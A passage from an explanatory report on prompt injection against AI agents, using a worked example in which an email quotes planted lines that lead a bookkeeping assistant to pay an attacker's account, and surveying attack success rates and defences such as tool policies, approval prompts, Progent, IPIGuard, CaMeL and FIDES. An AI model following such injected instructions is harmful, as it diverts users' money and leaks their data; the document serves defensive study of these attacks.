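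The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on that zero. However, the zero applies to the whole product with its safeguards, and attackers broke the model without these safeguards in 11 scenarios. By the usual statistical rule, zero out of 129 is also compatible with up to about 2% of similar scenarios being breakable. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

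Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt injection test, but in one respect it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the exception as text that users paste into the conversation themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

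A likely reason is that pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, without even the weak markers that separate a tool result from a request. If the bookkeeper pasted the Larkfield email into the chat instead of letting the assistant open it, the attacker's lines would appear to come from the bookkeeper, and a safeguard that inspects only tool results would miss them.

### Why repeated attempts matter

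Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a 2025 Gray Swan benchmark that can be compared with this formula. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The third column below shows the measured success rates for more attempts, and the fourth shows the results of a slightly different calculation.

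| Attempts | Formula, *p* = 4.7% | Measured | Two kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The formula is wrong because it uses the same *p* for every case. In practice, some combinations of user task, injected task and attack are much easier than others. The attacker succeeds on the easy cases within the first few attempts, and after that is mostly retrying cases that were unlikely to work.

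The last column assumes the simplest version of this, in which the attack never works in 37% of cases and each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After 100 attempts, the attack has succeeded in almost all the vulnerable cases, and the total stops at 63%. The 63% and 7.5% come from fitting the first and last measurements, so only the middle row tests the assumption, and the predicted rate there is within half a percentage point of the measured one. The fit doesn't show that 37% of cases are safe, because a case in which one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would look the same after 100 attempts.

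The screen test of Opus 5 shows the pattern more directly, because all the successful attacks came from one of its 14 scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, which puts the success rate in that one scenario at about 7.5%. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the formula would predict at least one success in about 66% of them.

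An uneven spread like this always makes the overall result lower than the formula predicts, as long as the attempts in each case are independent. But an attacker who sees why an attempt failed and rewrites the text may have a better chance next time, which the formula does not account for.

Averages can also hide how much the success rate depends on the way an agent reads and acts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, all 200 hijacking attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. Operators therefore need to know whether their own workflow is one of the vulnerable ones, which they can't learn from an average over other people's scenarios.

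### A low rate across millions of tasks

Even for one user, a success rate of 0.2% can add up over repeated attacks. If the bookkeeper's assistant read one strong injection a week and each had an independent 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year would be about 10%. Most firms probably receive fewer and weaker attacks than that.

For the assistant's developer, the expected number of hijackings is the number of tasks, times the share of tasks in which the agent reads an injection, times the success rate. Suppose that customers give the assistant 10 million tasks a day and that one in 10,000 contains a strong injection. At a success rate of 0.2%, the agent would be hijacked twice a day, or about 730 times a year. At 3.1%, it would be hijacked 31 times a day. The share of attacked tasks is invented here and is the least certain of the three quantities. It could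 be much lower, because the injections that Google found on the public web were mostly harmless or crude. It could also rise quickly if attacks became profitable.

Hijackings are also unlikely to occur at a steady rate of two a day. Anthropic points out that a piece of text on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can use it on everyone who has the same assistant. If paying an invoice were such a scenario, with a success rate of 7.5%, the same email sent to 10,000 firms would divert about 750 payments. The developer might see almost no hijackings for months and then hundreds in one morning, before anyone had time to change the model or add a filter. The size of the loss would depend on what the assistant could do without asking, such as whether it could pay an account the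 firm had never paid before.

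## Limiting the actions an agent may take

An operator can limit the damage from a hijacking without making the model more resistant to it. Software placed between the agent and its tools checks each call against a policy and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. The bookkeeper's assistant might still follow the planted instructions and try to pay the account ending 9026, but the software would block the payment.

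### The bound on harm

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. Let *R*(*P*) be the set of outcomes that any sequence of those calls can produce, starting from the firm's present bank balance, files and mailbox. If *h*(*r*) is the harm in outcome *r*, the most harm a hijacked agent can do is

*B*(*P*) = max { *h*(*r*) : *r* in *R*(*P*) }

This expression doesn't depend on the model. Even an attacker who controls the model completely, chooses every call and tries again after every refusal can only reach outcomes in *R*(*P*). If a stricter policy *P*′ allows only some of the calls that *P* allows, every outcome in *R*(*P*′) is also in *R*(*P*), so *B*(*P*′) ≤ *B*(*P*).

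The policy does not affect how readily the model adopts an injected goal. If hijackings occur in a share *q* of tasks, the expected harm from them is at most *q* × *B*(*P*) per task, and the policy lowers only *B*(*P*). The developer in the earlier estimate would still face about 730 hijackings a year, but each could do less harm. Attack success rates can obscure this, because a policy that blocks the injected task lowers the rate even if the model adopts the injected goal as often as before.

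The invoice example shows how much the choice of policy matters.

| What the policy allows | Worst outcome for money | Worst outcome for data and messages |
|---|---|---|
| All eight tools | The attacker receives the whole bank balance | The attacker receives every email and file the assistant can open, and writes to anyone in the bookkeeper's name |
| Only `read_email`, `look_up_supplier` and `make_payment` | The attacker receives the whole bank balance | A little text leaks out, if payments carry a reference line |
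| The same three tools, with payments only to accounts in the supplier records | Existing suppliers receive the whole bank balance | A supplier sees some text in a reference line |

Removing five tools prevents the theft of the contracts but doesn't stop a payment to the false account number. The fixed list of payees stops that payment, unless the attacker is also a supplier. In that case the firm could still overpay, but it would know who received the money and could ask for it back. With these limits, the assistant can no longer check the order or send Larkfield a confirmation.

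A cap on amounts would lower the bound further, but only if it applies to the total, since a limit of €2,000 per payment still permits fifty payments of €2,000. An agent can also get around the list of payees by taking several actions in sequence. In the loan example from Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the hijacked agent registered an outsider as a payment beneficiary. Similarly, an assistant that could edit the supplier records could add the attacker's account and then pay it, which would return the firm to the situation in the second row of the table.

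The bound also fails if the agent can affect the world without going through the check. In EchoLeak, the data leaked through a web address in Copilot's reply, so a rule on tool calls wouldn't have stopped it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

This approach comes from least privilege, an old principle in computer security that gives a program only the permissions its task requires. A second principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, with no way to bypass the check. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses both principles in its proposed system for authorising agents' calls.

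These principles address the confused deputy problem. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a protected billing file. A user who lacks that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it. The operating system checks only whether the compiler is allowed to write to the file. A bank that checks only the assistant's credentials makes the same mistake, because those credentials are equally valid for a payment to 4471 and a payment to 9026. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

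The agent still has to use some of what it reads. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the file's location, but also a request to send a copy to a stranger. The location fills in a detail of an action the user authorised, while sending the copy would be a new action. The agent may propose a call because of outside text, but the call may run only on the user's authority.

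An agent with fewer possible actions is also easier to check. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) points out that an agent can combine its tools in any order, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The paper compares removing some of an agent's functions to removing unused code from ordinary software so that attackers can't exploit it.

### Removing tools the task doesn't need

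AgentDojo includes a simple defence called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model picks the tools that the user's task will need, and the agent loses access to the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 57.7% to 7.5%. It works well on AgentDojo because many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker needs a tool that writes, such as one that sends email.

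In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent needs a payment tool to pay an invoice, and an attacker can make it use that tool to pay the wrong account. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a case that AgentDojo didn't test, in which a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation and the injected text takes effect only when a later task gives the agent the tool the attack needs.

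GPT-4o dates from 2024, but two papers from late 2026 report similar attack success rates for the filter. Their results differ on whether it reduces the share of tasks the agent completes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from existing logs for 76 tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5%. Without an attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% without it. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a new run on one of AgentDojo's settings, in which the attack success rate was 11.8% and the filter reduced the share of completed tasks from 79.2% to 58.3%.

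That fall amounts to ten of 48 runs, so its exact size is uncertain. A plausible reason for it is that the filter selects tools only once per task and can discard one that the agent later needs. In the same experiment, a gate that checked every call against written rules blocked every attack and reduced utility by 8.3 percentage points.

### Choosing from fixed actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design called the action selector. A developer writes a short list of permitted actions, and the model only matches the user's request to one of them. Ordinary software carries out the action, and the model never reads the result. The paper's example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page.

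For invoices, one action on the list could be "pay the open invoice from this supplier". The model would pick that action and fill in "Larkfield Paper". Conventional code would then find the invoice, compare it with the order, take the account number from the supplier records and make the payment. The attacker's lines in the email would have no effect, because no language model would read them.

The action selector therefore limits the harm and also keeps injected text away from the model, except for text that the user pastes into the request. Even then, the attacker can only trigger an action on the list.

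However, this design moves most of the work to the developer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that a file-organising assistant built this way would lose most of the model's ability to handle loosely worded searches. The bookkeeper, too, could ask only for what the developer had foreseen. "Pay the invoice that came in this morning" would fail unless the developer had written an action that finds invoices by date.

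Beurer-Kellner and colleagues derive this and five other designs from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Some of the other designs let the agent use outside data but fix its plan beforehand or keep the data apart from the model that chooses the calls.

### Rules on tools and arguments

A policy can also leave a tool in place and restrict how the agent uses it. Even tools that look harmless can need such restrictions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention `find`, a standard command for searching files that can also run code on the files it finds. They recommend giving the agent a version that only searches.

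Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system for writing and enforcing such rules. Each rule either allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. In Progent's notation, a rule for the Larkfield payment could be

```
allow make_payment when { account == "...4471" and amount <= 1840 }
```

Before each call runs, Progent applies the rules that forbid calls, then the ones that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It would therefore block a payment to 9026. By default, it then sends the agent the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can still pay the right account. The conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so this rule would also let the assistant pay Larkfield twice. To prevent that, the payment tool would have to keep a tally of payments, or someone would have to withdraw the permission after the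 first one.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent receives any outside content. People can add general rules that apply to every task; a company might forbid payments above a certain amount, for example. The model's rules can't allow a tool call that a general rule forbids.

Some tasks need more permissions as they proceed. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require another tool. Both the to-do list and the injected instruction reach the agent as text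 in an email.

After a tool call, the model can propose a new policy *P*′. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, then tests whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed (*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)). If so, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the new policy needs approval from a person or from a setting the user has chosen. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo runs, 6% of the updates needed approval.

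On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Utility changed little on either. GPT-4o ran the agent and also wrote the policies. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules brought the attack success rate to zero.

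Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing and these headline figures don't measure monotonic confinement. The 1.0% reflects how rarely GPT-4o wrote the attacker's call into the policy. When they kept the first policy throughout, the rate was 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it was zero. Most of the protection therefore came from a first policy written before the model had read anything untrusted.

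Progent also doesn't check everything an agent does. Shi and colleagues offer a version that runs as a separate proxy, which a user can add without changing the agent's code. This version can't check calls to built-in tools that bypass the proxy, so it doesn't provide complete mediation. Progent doesn't yet cover agents that click on a screen, and it doesn't check the text of the agent's replies.

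### The Rule of Two

Developers may want a quick test of a design before anyone writes detailed rules. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. Within a session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. C is broader than the trifecta's third condition, a way to send data out, because it also covers a payment that steals no data.

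The bookkeeper's assistant has all three properties, so the firm would have to give one up. Without A, the assistant could read only trustworthy mail. Meta suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, but this would fail here because the Larkfield email is genuine and quotes an attacker. Without B, the assistant couldn't access the firm's bank account, so it couldn't pay anyone. The remaining option is to give up C. For an email agent, Meta suggests allowing it to write only to trusted recipients, or having a person check each message first. For payments, the firm could limit the assistant to the list of payees from the table above, or require the bookkeeper's approval.

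An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web first and gain access to internal systems later, provided it can no longer communicate externally once it has that access.

Meta supports the rule with worked examples but reports no attack success rates. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences and as a supplement to least privilege. An agent that satisfies the rule can still give its user false information, and Meta acknowledges that the design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

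### Asking the user

When an agent needs the user's approval for a call, what an attacker can achieve depends on what the user will approve. Approval gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed rule, but it can handle cases that no one foresaw when writing the rules, such as a supplier that really has changed banks.

Approval helps most when the approval request contains what the user needs to spot the problem. If a hijacked agent tries to pay the wrong account, a bookkeeper who sees only "Pay Larkfield Paper €1,840?" has no reason to refuse. The request should also show that the payment would go to an account ending in 9026, while the supplier's account on file ends in 4471. Software has to take the first number from the actual call and the second from the supplier records, because a hijacked model could describe the payment in any way that suited the attacker.

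*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

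Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
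| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who were shown more information made better decisions, although they also refused slightly more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

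They were probably also more attentive than people are at work, because every second request was harmful. In normal use nearly all requests are legitimate, and users get used to approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

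The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these prompts with auto mode. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But it let the other 11% through, so it doesn't firmly limit an agent's actions either.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay attention to what they approve. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports it covers. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and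 in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code is in the script.

One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often and about larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and others that let the user edit a call before approving it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because of quality and not safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

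The firm could also reserve prompts for unusual cases. If the assistant paid accounts on file without asking and stopped only for new ones, the bookkeeper might see a few prompts a year and have good reason to look closely at each. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user could approve an outgoing email with data hidden in invisible characters. They also expect review to be much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop.

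### Who chooses the limits

An agent's developer knows its tools but not the user's task, and the user is unlikely to write rules for every request. A model can write them in seconds, though it may allow too much or leave out something the task needs. Progent combines general rules written by people with task rules written by a model. This is a reasonable compromise because the model's mistakes can't override the firm's prohibitions. Progent's guarantees still depend on the rules being correct, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which includes an outside assessment of Progent, calls writing them by hand error-prone.

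If the model writes the policy after seeing only the user's request, it can make mistakes, but an attacker can't influence it. Once it has read the Larkfield email, the planted lines can influence the policy as well as the agent. Sequeira and Iqbal criticise Progent and two other systems for this weakness. Shi and colleagues reduce the risk by having the model decide whether an update is necessary before it sees the tool's result, but the model still sees the result when it writes the new rules. They tested three kinds of attack on the updates, with every expansion approved automatically, and found only a marginal increase in the attack success rate. Those tests used older models and attacks, so they don't show how well the system would resist a determined attacker today.

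The solver can detect that a policy allows more actions than before, but it can't determine whether the user's task justifies them. Someone still has to decide that, and if a person does it by clicking through prompts, approval fatigue is a problem here too.

A policy that can only be narrowed isn't necessarily safe either. Suppose the first policy allowed payments to any account because the bookkeeper's request didn't mention one. After reading the doctored email, the model might restrict payments to the account ending 9026. The solver would correctly accept this as a narrowing, since the old policy already allowed that payment. The check prevents the attacker from gaining new permissions, but it can't fix a first policy that was too broad.

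A list of payees in the firm's own records avoids this problem, as long as the assistant can't edit the list and nobody edits it on the assistant's advice. If someone emails the firm to say that Larkfield has changed banks, an employee should call Larkfield on a number the firm already has before updating the record.

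## Fixing the plan in advance and tracking where data came from

A list of known payees protects the Larkfield payment because the firm already has Larkfield's account on file. The same list would stop the assistant from paying a plumber the firm has never used before, even if the bookkeeper typed the plumber's account number into the request. If the firm dropped the list so the assistant could pay the plumber, the payment to 9026 would go through again. No fixed setting suits both tasks, because the account number should come from the firm's records for Larkfield and from the bookkeeper's own request for the plumber.

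*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of applying one rule to every request on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to change its plan as it works. Without a defence or an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks. It completed 18.3% under a rule that accepted only values from the user's request. Under a rule that accepted any value the agent had come across, it completed 35.0%, but attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. With rules chosen separately for each request, it completed 36.7%, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time.

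A model can make that choice from the user's request alone, as it does when it writes Progent's first policy. If the user writes "Please pay the Larkfield Paper invoice that came in this morning", the model can infer before anyone opens the email that the task involves reading mail, making one payment and perhaps confirming it.

### Writing the plan first

In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes the whole sequence of tool calls from the request before running any of them, so a tool result cannot add a step. Planning is harder because the model does not yet know the amount on the invoice, or even which email contains it.

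An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IPIGuard*, have the model write its plan as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow from call A to call B means that B needs A's result. The arrows never form a loop, so the agent can always find an order in which to make the calls. The model builds the graph from the request, the tool descriptions and background information that the user trusts, and it marks every argument it can't know yet as unknown. A graph for the invoice might contain these calls:

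| Call | Known when planning | Unknown when planning | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_email` | the inbox | | |
| 2. `read_email` | | which message | 1 |
| 3. `search_files` | "Larkfield order" | | |
| 4. `make_payment` | | account and amount | 2, 3 |
| 5. `send_email` | "Payment sent" | Larkfield's address | 2, 4 |

When the agent reaches a call with unknown arguments, the model fills them in from the results so far. It may also need a step that wasn't in the plan. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a user wants to reply in the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug. The plan contains a single call for reading messages, but the workspace has four channels. During the run, IPIGuard lets the agent add calls that only read data, but it forbids unplanned calls that change something, such as making a payment or sending a message.

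An and colleagues consider reading steps added to the plan harmless, even if injected text prompted them. This is doubtful when a tool opens web pages, because a page's address can carry data out, as it did in EchoLeak. AgentDojo counts some visits to an attacker's web address as successful attacks, but An and colleagues dismiss these as having no real-world impact. Ma and colleagues instead treat web addresses as sensitive arguments.

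A fixed plan also doesn't protect a payment whose account number is still unknown when the plan is made. To reduce this risk, IPIGuard prompts the model, while it fills in the payment, to write any instruction it finds in the data as a separate new call. The software never runs that call but falsely reports that it succeeded, and the model goes back to the user's payment. An and colleagues chose this method because it is easier to train and prompt models to follow instructions than to ignore them.

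The IPIGuard paper tested GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo with four kinds of attack. On average, IPIGuard reduced the attack success rate from 13.2% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67% of tasks with IPIGuard and 68% without it. The paper also measured how much each part of the design contributed against the most effective attack.

| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
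|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 49.9% |
| Fixed plan only | 3.2% | 42.1% |
| Fixed plan and added reading | 4.8% | 52.5% |
| Fixed plan and pretended calls | 0.3% | 49.8% |
| All three | 0.6% | 57.1% |

The fixed plan provides most of the protection. The rest, a few percentage points, depends on the model turning the attacker's text into a harmless extra call, and An and colleagues tested this only with standard attack texts. A false statement that Larkfield has changed banks contains no instruction, so the model might copy the new account number into the payment.

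With the defence, the average task took 13.9 seconds instead of 7.1, and the model read about 14,600 tokens instead of 6,200. Using a stronger model, o4-mini, to write the plans while GPT-4o-mini carried them out raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 57% to 64%, and raised the cost of the whole test only from $6.73 to $7.99.

IPIGuard guarantees that a tool call that changes something will run only if the plan contains it. This depends on the planner having seen only trusted text and on the tools having been correctly sorted into those that read and those that write. In the invoice task, the assistant could make only one payment, but the guarantee doesn't determine who receives it.

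Some requests don't fit a fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it, IPIGuard won't add the payments, and An and colleagues advise users not to make such requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The steps depend on it in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in only 10% of the travel tasks and 5% of the workspace tasks.

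### CaMeL: a program and a model without tools

A plan gives stronger protection if the model that wrote it never reads the attacker's text, even while filling in arguments. Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, works this way. One model plans and can call tools, while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Software stores the second model's answers in named variables, which the planner can tell tools to use without seeing their contents.

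CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), builds on this pattern. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes CaMeL as a planner that writes a program and an interpreter that checks the program's data flow. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program line by line. According to Ma and colleagues, each value carries a record of its source, which CaMeL calls a capability. The interpreter can therefore check this record against a policy before passing the value to a tool.

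For the invoice, the planner could write a program like this one, in which `extract` stands for a question to the quarantined model:

```
messages = read_email("inbox")
invoice  = extract(messages, "amount and account on Larkfield invoice")
order    = search_files("Larkfield order")
total    = extract(order, "order total")
supplier = look_up_supplier("Larkfield Paper")

if invoice.amount == total:
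    make_payment(amount=total, account=supplier.account)
    send_email(to=supplier.email, text="Payment sent")
```

The planner writes the whole program before the assistant opens the inbox. When the program runs, only the quarantined model reads the attacker's lines. The attacker may use them to ask for the customer contracts, but the quarantined model can't search files or send email, and no step in the program carries out the attacker's request.

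The lines can still affect what `extract` returns. Suppose they persuade the quarantined model that the account on the invoice ends in 9026. The interpreter would then hold these values:

| Value | Content | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| `invoice.account` | 9026 | an email thread that outsiders wrote in |
| `invoice.amount` | €1,840 | the same thread |
| `total` | €1,840 | the firm's own files |
| `supplier.account` | 4471 | the firm's supplier records |

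If the firm's policy is that a payee's account must come from the user's request or the supplier records, the payment to 4471 goes ahead. A less careful planner might have written `account=invoice.account`. The interpreter would then block payment to any account number taken from the email, whether it was the attacker's 9026 or the correct 4471, because the policy depends only on the number's source. A poorly written program could leave a legitimate invoice unpaid, but it couldn't send money to the attacker's account.

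With this design, injected text can't rewrite the program, and a value from a forbidden source can't reach a tool. Both guarantees hold even if the attacker completely controls the quarantined model. They depend on a trustworthy request, an interpreter without flaws, an accurate record of each value's source and a policy that covers every harmful argument. They don't ensure that an extracted value is correct. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends on as if it were genuine.

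The planner also has to write the program without knowing what the agent will find, which can be a serious handicap on open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of four models, so its attack success rate of zero there is weak evidence that it is secure.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Computer scientists have studied information-flow control, which restricts where data may go, since the 1970s. Its basic method, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes it, is to attach labels that stay with data for as long as a system holds it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft applied this method to agents in a system called FIDES.

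Each piece of data in FIDES has a trust label and a secrecy label. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ as the sign for combining labels:

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

A summary of a trusted order and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, however little of the email it contains. A finer version of the labels lists the people who may read the data and those who may have written it. For two pieces *x* and *y*:

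readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If the bookkeeper and the director may read a contract, and the bookkeeper and Larkfield may read an invoice, only the bookkeeper may read a document that combines them.

Before each call, FIDES compares these labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. Let ℓ(*f*) be the label on the choice of tool *f*, which reflects everything the model had read when it made that choice, and let ℓ(*x*₁), …, ℓ(*x*ₙ) be the labels on the arguments. A call with real consequences may run only if

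ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*x*ₙ) is trusted.

A call that sends data *x* to a group of recipients may run only if

recipients ⊆ readers(*x*).

Either rule alone would prevent the theft of the contracts. Once the assistant has read the planted lines, it makes every later choice in an untrusted context, so the first rule blocks the outgoing email. The second rule blocks the email because the stranger isn't allowed to read the contracts.

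The first rule also blocks the legitimate payment, since the assistant has to read the same email to learn about the invoice. FIDES avoids this by hiding data from the planner when the data would make its context less trusted. The planner sees the trusted parts of a tool result, with variable names in place of the rest. It can pass a variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about its contents, or open it, which gives the planner's context the stricter label.

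A policy can set different rules for each argument of a call. For a message, it might require a trusted recipient but allow text from a web search. For the invoice, the firm would want the account number and the amount to come from trusted sources, which are the supplier records and the order. If the assistant copied either one from the email, the policy would block the payment.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about hidden data before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The software can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. Since the answer carries only one bit, a policy may let the planner see it and still create the event. An attacker could get a false yes into the planner's context but couldn't add an instruction.

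### What FIDES guarantees and what it costs

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the firm's data that differ only in their secrets, and let *g* be the effect of a particular series of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) to look the same to anyone who can see only public data. Secrets therefore can't flow directly into an outgoing message, but they can influence which calls the agent makes. If the assistant emailed Larkfield to confirm payments only when the firm's balance was above a certain level, Larkfield could learn something about the balance from not receiving an email. Preventing this would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

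The proof assumes that user messages, tool descriptions and the agent's configuration are trustworthy and that the labels are correct. It does not cover side channels such as timing.

In tests on AgentDojo in May 2025, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's checks counted three attacks on FIDES as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and discounted them. Some of the excluded attacks had only altered text, and others had led to actions the policy allowed, such as Slack messages without links. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, about as many as against the tool filter (20).

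The next table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Under the same kind of policy, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent's. But its average utility was 50%, compared with 84% for an agent with no protection. Part of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Another part came from GPT-4o confusing variables or failing to use the quarantined model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, reached 68% utility in the travel setting, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Today's models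 would probably lose even less utility.

AgentDojo doesn't include these labels, so Costa and colleagues added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator can't do this, because nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will choose. Marking more fields as untrusted would be safer but would make more tasks fail. Each question to the quarantined model also adds a turn, which takes time and tokens. Costa and colleagues left improving this efficiency to later work.

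### Rules based on who wrote the content

CaMeL and FIDES hide untrusted text from the planner. Ma and colleagues' ROPE lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It checks only the sensitive arguments of calls that change something or send data out, verifying that each value appears in a source allowed for the current task.

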